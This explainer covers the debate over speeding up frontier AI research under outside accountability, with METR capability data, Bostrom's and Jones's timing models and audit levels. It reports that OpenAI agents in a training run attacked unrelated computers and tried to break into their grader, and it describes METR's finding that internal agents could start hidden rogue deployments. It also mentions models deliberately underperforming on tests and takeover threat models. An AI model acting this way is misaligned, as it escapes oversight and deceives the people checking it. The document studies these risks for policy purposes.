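# Accelerating AI capabilities research, external accountability and safety

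## What the dispute is about

The debate over accelerating AI is about how fast companies and governments should push the development of more capable AI, and what protects everyone else while they do. One camp wants more money and effort behind that development, with auditors, regulators, courts and the public holding developers to account for what they build. Its opponents think the speed itself is dangerous, because methods for controlling AI improve more slowly than AI does, and they want the work slowed or stopped. The debate is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

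### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is work that enables AI systems to do more, such as write longer programs, prove harder theorems or complete tasks without help. Safety research is work that makes those systems less dangerous. Much of it concerns alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The rest includes monitoring what systems do, testing them for dangerous abilities and guarding them against theft.

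In practice, safety research and capabilities research overlap. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it in 2017 partly to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down exactly. Five years later it helped turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT, and a commercial race followed. OpenAI now says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher, due by March 2028, that could advance both "deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

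Publishing evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research can help other developers speed up too. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to the opening notice of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked showing other developers how to go faster.

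A policy of "slow capabilities, fund safety" requires someone to classify each project as capabilities or safety, and many projects are both. Staffing figures have the same problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. An outsider cannot tell from that figure how much of the work also made the models better products.

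### What makes AI more capable

Training and running an AI model requires compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity. The developer first pretrains the model, teaching it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. It then draws out particular abilities with techniques such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for getting a task right. More compute allows bigger training runs and more experiments, while better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. Until recently, people developed all of these methods, but AI systems now do part of that work.

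Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, but people use the term loosely. OpenAI applies it to any process by which AI accelerates the development of later AI, which is already happening. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs its own successor with no human involved, which no system does yet.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, explains in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* why automating AI research worries people. Perhaps only dozens of people in the world produce the most important advances in AI. If a company had a system as good as they are, it could run thousands or millions of copies at once, and each generation could design a better one. Estimates from interviews with AI researchers range from a twofold to a twentyfold speed-up, and some of Davidson's are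 far higher. The technologist Ramez Naam disagrees, calculating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that the estimate could be wrong.

"Accelerating" can mean spending more on research, building more compute, removing rules that slow developers down, or handing more of the research to AI. A government can subsidize data centers and pass a strict audit law in the same year. A company can also speed up without adding chips faster than before. METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which means steady compute growth would not have kept the pace of progress steady.

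### What counts as a catastrophe

The argument about speed mainly concerns two kinds of disaster. In a loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop them. In mass-casualty misuse, an AI system follows the instructions of a user who is trying to kill many people, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid.

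Loss of control can vary in severity. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. That would be a serious incident but well short of a catastrophe. At the extreme, Ajeya Cotra of METR fears that AI that rapidly improves itself could lead to systems able to invent new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

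Cotra's words appear in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In the same article, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, warns of a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or a government falls. Mother Jones calls that timing an outlier. Most people in the same small community expect such risks to be years away, and many of the premises remain contested outside it.

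Lost jobs, fraud and surveillance are also reasons to hold AI companies to account, and for some people they are the main ones. A court can compensate the victim of a fraud, and a legislature can repair a bad labor policy a few years late, but no institution can repair the damage after a catastrophe of the kind Cotra describes. This difference matters to the argument over speed.

### The range of positions

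People at one end of the dispute would speed up AI capabilities research under external accountability, which means that people outside the developer can see what it does, judge it by a standard and impose consequences. Each part is necessary. An inspector with full access but no power to impose consequences can only observe, and a regulator who can levy large fines but has no access must guess when to levy them.

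Advocates of pacing want to slow the growth of frontier capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one way to do this. Developers would agree on a measured level of capability and promise not to pass it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. They would then set the next limit.

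Advocates of a halt want a ban on building more capable general AI, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Pacing can be hard to distinguish from this, since a limit whose conditions nobody can meet is in effect a halt. Pacing also overlaps with support for faster research. Someone who would fund research generously but let an auditor block any model that fails its tests is willing to slow frontier development sometimes.

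Another position is to accelerate capabilities research and leave safety to the companies. Donald Trump's administration has encouraged developers to police themselves, ETV Bharat reports. Advocates of accountability and advocates of a slowdown disagree with each other, but both reject this position.

### How fast AI is moving

METR's best-known yardstick is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each one takes. They give the same tasks to an AI agent and fit a curve to its successes and failures, which one can write as

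P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon: the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A horizon of eight hours does not mean that the agent works for eight hours. Nor does it mean that the agent can do an experienced employee's day of work, since METR's tasks are self-contained and the people it times come to them cold, like a new hire or a freelancer.

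In March 2025 the time horizon of the best models was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the harder set because its old one gave unreliable readings above 16 hours.

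AI models lag behind on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none useful, and that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answer, which it cannot do for the choice of a research direction.

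Companies' internal records show even weaker performance. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On real work at OpenAI, then, agents succeed half the time only on tasks that would take a person a few hours at most, far short of 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws on such data to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. Naam is right about the current level, but the trend is less reassuring, because both of OpenAI's figures have at least doubled since March, when they were 23% and 13%.

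A second line of evidence comes from pretraining. Developers score a pretrained model on text it has never seen by its loss, also known as log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Pretraining loss is the average, over N pieces of text, of how poorly the model predicted each piece from everything before it, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. A drop of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics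 when their loss reached about 0.76.

"Seven times" overstates how much overall AI progress has sped up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had made its gains after pretraining. Progress in the slow baseline years was therefore slow only when measured by loss. Pachocki credits the 2026 drop mostly to long-term research and compute investment, and less to automation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues similarly in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated ideas and unused compute at once. If that is right, part of the drop was catching up and will not repeat. Pachocki nevertheless thinks AI could conceivably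 set off a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would move fast enough to let developers use them all.

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic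 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

Older measurements disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates a speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, but one of its four measures shows no speed-up. That measure allows a model five attempts at a piece of code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, found mixed evidence of a speed-up. The November figures have since made a speed-up considerably more likely, though its size is uncertain and Anthropic still holds the most telling data.

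### From the pause letter to the White House Accord

The public argument began in earnest in March 2023. Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also asked developers to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with independent outside experts auditing compliance. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

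The question arose again in the summer of 2026. In July employees of AI companies published their own open letter. A security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, occurred the same month. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the essay's title as "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call. When the essay appeared, METR's researchers were inside Anthropic gathering the data that would show the company moving about twice as fast as before.

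OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that under the White House Accord of September 29, the laboratories agreed to "establish standards and best practices" for safety. A slowdown had much less support from governments. Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call, and Beijing also rejected a slowdown.

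## The case for speeding up research

Trump refused to slow down, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to Business Today. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that he also called fear of AI a "hoax". Huang has a commercial reason as well, since Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips.

The administration's main reason for speeding up AI research is rivalry with China, but most of the case for doing so doesn't depend on that rivalry. Supporters make four independent arguments: delay leads to avoidable deaths and slower growth, engineers find a technology's dangers by building and using it, society can correct harms as they appear, and lawmakers who write rules early don't yet know enough to write them well.

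### What a year of delay costs

Disease and aging kill tens of millions of people a year. According to the argument from delay, sufficiently advanced AI would prevent most of those deaths, and slowing capabilities research postpones the day it starts to do so. If this is right, a slowdown would lead to deaths that could have been prevented, and anyone who proposes one has to show that it would save more lives than would be lost.

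The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience, now makes this argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the toll at 170,000 deaths a day. Bostrom writes that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies," in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban.

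About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.7%, die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths but might also kill everyone. Delaying it by a year would then lead to the deaths of 0.7% of the people now alive, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of them on average. So the delay would save as many lives as it loses if it lowered extinction risk by about 0.7 percentage points. The exact threshold is somewhat lower, about 0.6 points if the risk without a delay is 20%, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

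Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation startup Mechanize and a careful defender of acceleration, accepts this framing. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgments fit the arithmetic, since the first delay reduces risk by ten points per year and the second by a tenth of a point. Barnett also says that a decade's delay would result in nearly a billion deaths. That estimate is too high, as the figure would be about 620 million at today's death rate.

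The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death | 0.7 points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.4 points |
| AI gives everyone ten more years of life | 0.15 points |
| AI prevents every death, and ten future people count for each person alive | 0.07 points |
| AI prevents every death, and 10²³ future people count | less than a trillionth of a point |

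The third row measures years of life lost instead of deaths. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI would raise that to 50, someone who dies during the delay loses ten years, while extinction would take 50 years from everyone.

Even if new cures take ten years to pass through trials and reach clinics, a year's delay in AI would push them back by a year, and people would die in that extra year whom the cures could have saved. The delay would cause fewer deaths only if something other than AI set the pace. For example, if hospitals and drug factories will not be ready until 2045 whatever happens, delaying AI from 2028 to 2029 would cause no extra deaths. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can) would not lower death rates quickly, since medicines need long trials and then more time to reach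 most of the world.

None of this measures how much risk a year of delay removes, which depends on what researchers would do with the time and is disputed separately. The arithmetic also treats a death from cancer and a death caused by an AI company as equal losses, which many people do not. Nobody chose to give the patient cancer, but a developer that launches a dangerous system chooses to risk eight billion lives without people's consent. Bostrom also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to prefer an early launch, while the young and comfortable have reason to prefer a later one.

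### Whether cures need frontier AI

One premise of this case, that slowing frontier AI would slow the cures, deserves more doubt than it usually gets. Governments can pay for AI in science directly, and the United States has begun to organize this. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI. According to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025), its purpose is to boost the country's scientific research capacity, partly by sharing government data sets with universities and companies. Twenty-four companies, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed memorandums of understanding that December.

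The Genesis Mission is mainly about using AI, and someone could support that while opposing work to make frontier models more capable. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual example of a tool that helps medicine but can't do much else. If tools like it can deliver most of the medical benefit, a country can slow the development of general models and lose little.

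Barnett argues that curing aging will require progress across the economy, which only general-purpose AI agents that can stand in for human workers will bring. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, he says, because they depended on other industries that did not yet exist, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He adds that the same generality makes such agents dangerous, so nobody can remove the danger without removing much of the benefit. This position is coherent, but it weakens the argument that slowing AI delays cures. If a cure depends on progress across the economy, AI research is only one of the things holding it up, and a year's delay in AI may delay cures by well under a year.

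### Barnett's objection to the longtermist case for delay

The last row of the table is the longtermist case for caution. Longtermists hold that people who might live in the distant future matter enormously because there could be so many of them. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated that a civilization spread through space could support far more than 10²³ human lives. Compared with that number, a few billion lives saved by faster technology are negligible, and almost any reduction in extinction risk justifies almost any delay.

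Barnett objects that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over such long periods. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years. Nobody would accept a devastating war today because someone calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years, and Barnett sees no reason to treat AI differently.

He also argues that Bostrom's calculation was made for risks like asteroids. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life on Earth to settle space, but AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build a civilization and settle space themselves. Barnett says this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would not leave the future without intelligent life. He concludes that the loss to the present generation should be weighed against the lives AI could save in that generation. Barnett thinks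 the benefits should be about as large as the dangers, because an AI able to design machines that could kill everyone could also design treatments for aging.

Barnett rejects the objection that a civilization of machines might feel nothing and so have no value. He thinks it rests on a confusion about consciousness, since nobody has shown that only biological brains can support it. Even if the objection were right, advocates of delay would have to show that waiting puts the world on a permanently better path, because merely postponing an AI takeover would achieve very little in the long run.

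The point about asteroids is weaker than it looks. Even if Barnett is 99% sure that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one, a 1% chance of losing 10²³ lives is still an expected loss of 10²¹, and the threshold for delay barely changes. So the argument has to rest on the claim that long-term effects are unpredictable, and that claim is weakest for extinction. A critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that people cannot forecast the politics of the year 3000, but they can forecast that an extinct species will have none. Barnett's request for evidence that delay has a lasting effect is harder to answer. If a year's delay leaves the danger unchanged, it does not benefit future generations, however many there are.

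### How much risk growth is worth

The other loss from delaying AI is economic growth, and economists have a standard way to weigh growth against existential risk. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones analyzes when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), gives the full model.

In the simple version, people choose how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a chance δ of ending the world. Consumption grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). The best moment to stop is when

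v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States today v is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises until the gamble is no longer worth it.

Jones tries a growth rate of 10% a year, five times the American norm, and an extinction risk of 1% a year. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so society should run the AI until v has climbed from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the utility function, the formula that turns consumption into well-being. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so v rises slowly. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of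 extinction over that time.

The answer is very different if well-being has a ceiling. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and γ is 1 for logarithmic utility. At γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% total risk. At γ = 3, it should accept 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not start under any of these functions. Jones calls the 1% and 2% "completely made up", so the model cannot be used to decide what to do. It does show that the decision depends heavily on a risk estimate that nobody can pin down to within a factor of two.

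A second version treats the danger as a single gamble at the moment of launch. It also allows for an AI that halves the death rate, and for one that makes consumption infinite overnight. These are the largest extinction risks worth accepting:

| Utility function | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
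| Close to logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth hardly changes the second and third rows, because well-being has a ceiling there and infinite consumption only takes people up to it. Longer life changes them a great deal, because a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk are the same kind of benefit. If γ is 2 or more, as is common in the economics literature, the case for taking large risks therefore depends on medical advances. An AI that made everyone rich but no healthier would then justify an extinction risk of only a few percent.

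Giving more weight to future people does not always favor caution. If AI only brings wealth, the acceptable risk of extinction falls toward zero as future people count for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in Jones's example rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. I would not put much weight on that result, and neither should people who favor acceleration, because it implies that doubling lifespans is worth almost any risk of extinction.

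Jones notes that the model's main omission is that spending on safety might lower the risk, and that it may be best to wait until it has. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to let society pause, and in August 2025 corrected an error in the code. In the corrected version, some pause is best in certain cases where the original results favored no pause at all. In a follow-up paper listed in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones considers how much to spend on reducing the risk.

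### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves consumption aside and counts years of life. It considers only the interests of people who already exist, and it starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching is better when

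(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Few people propose waiting forever, so the more useful model asks how long to wait. It amounts to a rule: keep waiting as long as

k·p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the risk of launching now, k is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The left side is how much another year of safety work reduces the risk. The right side is the lives lost by waiting that year, calculated almost exactly as in the break-even sum above.

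The resulting delays are mostly short. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is eight months. The best delay is zero if the risk starts at 5%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. Very slow safety work also favors an early launch, because waiting then barely reduces the risk.

These results depend heavily on one simplification. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, to give people 40 years of remaining life. The actual rate is 0.7%, because most people alive are young and will die much later. At 0.7%, the same rule gives a delay of nearly twelve years instead of eight months. The true answer is somewhat shorter than twelve years, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but still far longer than eight months. At a starting risk of 5%, the rule still favors launching at once.

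Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reasons that researchers learn most from the system itself. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. Once it arrives, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for the year after. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to skip the five-year wait if possible, pause for sixteen months with the finished system, and launch it 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

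This is the best safety argument for speeding up capabilities research, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that safety work will accelerate sharply once AGI exists, which nobody has been able to test. The second is that the developer will stop for sixteen months when the commercial temptation to continue is greatest, although Bostrom himself puts the leader's advantage over its rivals at a few months.

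Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summed up the message of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as "we should go for it", but the paper endorses no particular policy. It focuses on existing people, and in the LessWrong discussion of the paper Bostrom wrote, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". Critics there objected that this focus settles the answer before the modeling starts, because if only the living count and only AI can save them from death, of course they should gamble. Bostrom answered that governments usually care about an even narrower group, their own citizens. He also concedes that a breakthrough against aging without AGI could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely one is.

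### Learning by building

Barnett's other main argument is that technologies become safe through use. Nobody can list all the ways a complicated machine will fail before people use it, so engineers discover failures in use and fix them in the next version. Barnett argues that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia all became safer this way, and that a halt to AI development would mostly interrupt the same process. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* records a related argument, that safety work goes best just before researchers build the dangerous system, and the worry that a pause would end in a sudden jump in capabilities.

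Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that many safety measures make the world more fragile, because when they fail they fail all at once. He says that if weak models spread first, society can build up an "immune system" against them and strengthen it as the models improve, but that if the first model to spread is very powerful, there will be no defenses in place.

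There is good evidence that building AI systems reveals dangers. The New Indian Express reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in a training run attacked unrelated computers, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Theory alone could not have established that these particular agents would do this. But the episode also counts against Barnett's view that the good behavior of current models is probably genuine.

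The comparison to aircraft is flawed because planes crash one at a time. Engineers could study each wreck and change the next design, and a bad design never killed everyone. Learning from failure also takes time between versions. At the present pace, a defense built against this spring's models may have to work against much stronger ones by autumn. Narayanan's argument actually supports using weak models early and widely, which is compatible with slower growth at the frontier and would probably benefit from it.

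### Correcting harms as they appear

Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant, makes the case from a business perspective. In *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, a TIME article written with two colleagues, Kumar (2026) opposes a coordinated pause. According to Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026), the article argues that the future lies in networks of specialized agents under close control rather than in one all-powerful system. Kumar's slogan is "advance and control", meaning that companies should start with high-volume work where results are clear and feedback is fast, and build in controls before they expand. His reasoning is that mistakes in such work show up quickly and somebody is answerable for them.

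This is sensible advice for a bank or an insurer, even though Cognizant sells this kind of work, but the argument covers only the AI that customers see. The rogue deployments that worry METR would start inside the developers, before any customer has the model, so controls on an insurer's claims process would not affect them.

Barnett supports the broader claim with history. He knows of no case in which general caution toward a large change clearly proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialized more slowly. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because no society could have looked back on its own extinction and regretted moving too fast. Past success in correcting harms shows only that societies can recover from similar harms.

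Some people who want rapid progress think that going faster now will slow it down later. The columnist John Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) that a disaster could bring a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. This gives accelerationists who expect even one serious accident a self-interested reason to take the argument seriously. Rao (2026) writes in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". According to Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who signed the employees' letter on pacing, wants only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

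### Rules written too early

The last argument is that a good safety rule has to fit the way a system actually fails, and lawmakers can only guess at that before the system exists. A wrong guess may block useful products while missing the real danger. Bostrom lists several ways regulation or a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Box-ticking could crowd out serious safety work. A national security exemption could move development into the military, where the public sees less of it. A temporary ban could become permanent.

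Some skeptics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for rules. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, OpenAI could afford a costly licensing system more easily than a new competitor could.

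In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan accept that slowing AI could deprive the world of cures and cheap robotic labor. But they argue that the government should act now on measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, so that it can slow AI down later if necessary. Waiting for clear evidence also has a drawback, because a legislature may need a year or more to pass a law, and the models the law was meant to cover will be obsolete by then.

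A rule can also make the launch decision depend on evidence gathered later. Bostrom models a developer that tests its system repeatedly, launches when the results are good and waits when they are bad. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and adds about a year and a half to the wait. The benefit disappears if the people in charge can ignore a failed test.

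## How outside accountability is supposed to make speed safe

People who want fast AI research under external accountability expect outsiders to catch dangerous work before it does serious harm, so the rest can go ahead at full speed. Suppose a developer claims its new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. An outsider gets access to the model, tests the claim against a standard and reports the result. If the claim is false, someone with authority fines the developer or blocks the model. Developers who expect this will do the safety work beforehand.

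### Five requirements

The outsider needs access to more than the public product, because a company may be using a stronger model internally than the one it sells.

The outsider also needs to be independent, meaning able to report bad news without being worse off for it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved accounts that hid the debts of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting.

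Outside accountability needs a standard, preferably one the developer can't rewrite. In February 2026 Anthropic largely dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026). Anthropic's chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

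Timeliness matters because a finding is useful only while it can still change what the developer does. Finally, someone needs the power to punish the developer or stop it. A developer that would gain G by cutting a corner has a financial reason not to do so only if

q × F > G

where q is the chance that outsiders detect the violation and act on it, and F is what the punishment costs the developer. Access, independence, a clear standard and timeliness all raise q, while power determines F. A $3 million fine won't deter a shortcut worth $50 million even if detection is certain. An order to stop works differently, because it takes away the gain itself.

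On paper, the main American instruments meet these requirements very unevenly:

| Instrument | Access | Independence | Standard | Timeliness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit lasting weeks or months | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Continuous audit over several years | Full | Strong | Partial | Strong | None |
| White House Accord | Unspecified | Partial | None yet | Unspecified | None outside the company |
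| Federal testing before release | If the developer agrees | Partial | Secret | Strong | None |
| California and New York laws | Reports only | None | Mostly the developer's own | After incidents | Small fines |
| Illinois law | Broad | Fairly strong | Mostly the developer's own | Yearly | Small fines |
| American AI Security Act (a bill) | Broad | Strong | Not yet written | Strong | Can block release |
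| Embedded evaluator | Broad | Depends on who pays | Depends on the contract | Strong | None without a regulator |
| Liability | Through the courts, after harm | Strong | Set by courts | Weak | Damages, up to the company's assets |

### What an auditor can find out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for outside scrutiny. It defines a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using non-public information. Auditors would check for deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because tests of one model reveal little about a different model that staff use internally, or about whether managers listen to warnings.

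Audits vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
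| AAL-2 | Months; sample training logs, incident records, staff interviews, the model without its safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring systems; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
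| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers get, and looks for signs that the model deliberately did badly on tests. At AAL-3, auditors track the company's compute use to catch undisclosed training runs. At AAL-4, which draws on arms control, several independent teams would check one another's work, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay rewards to whistleblowers.

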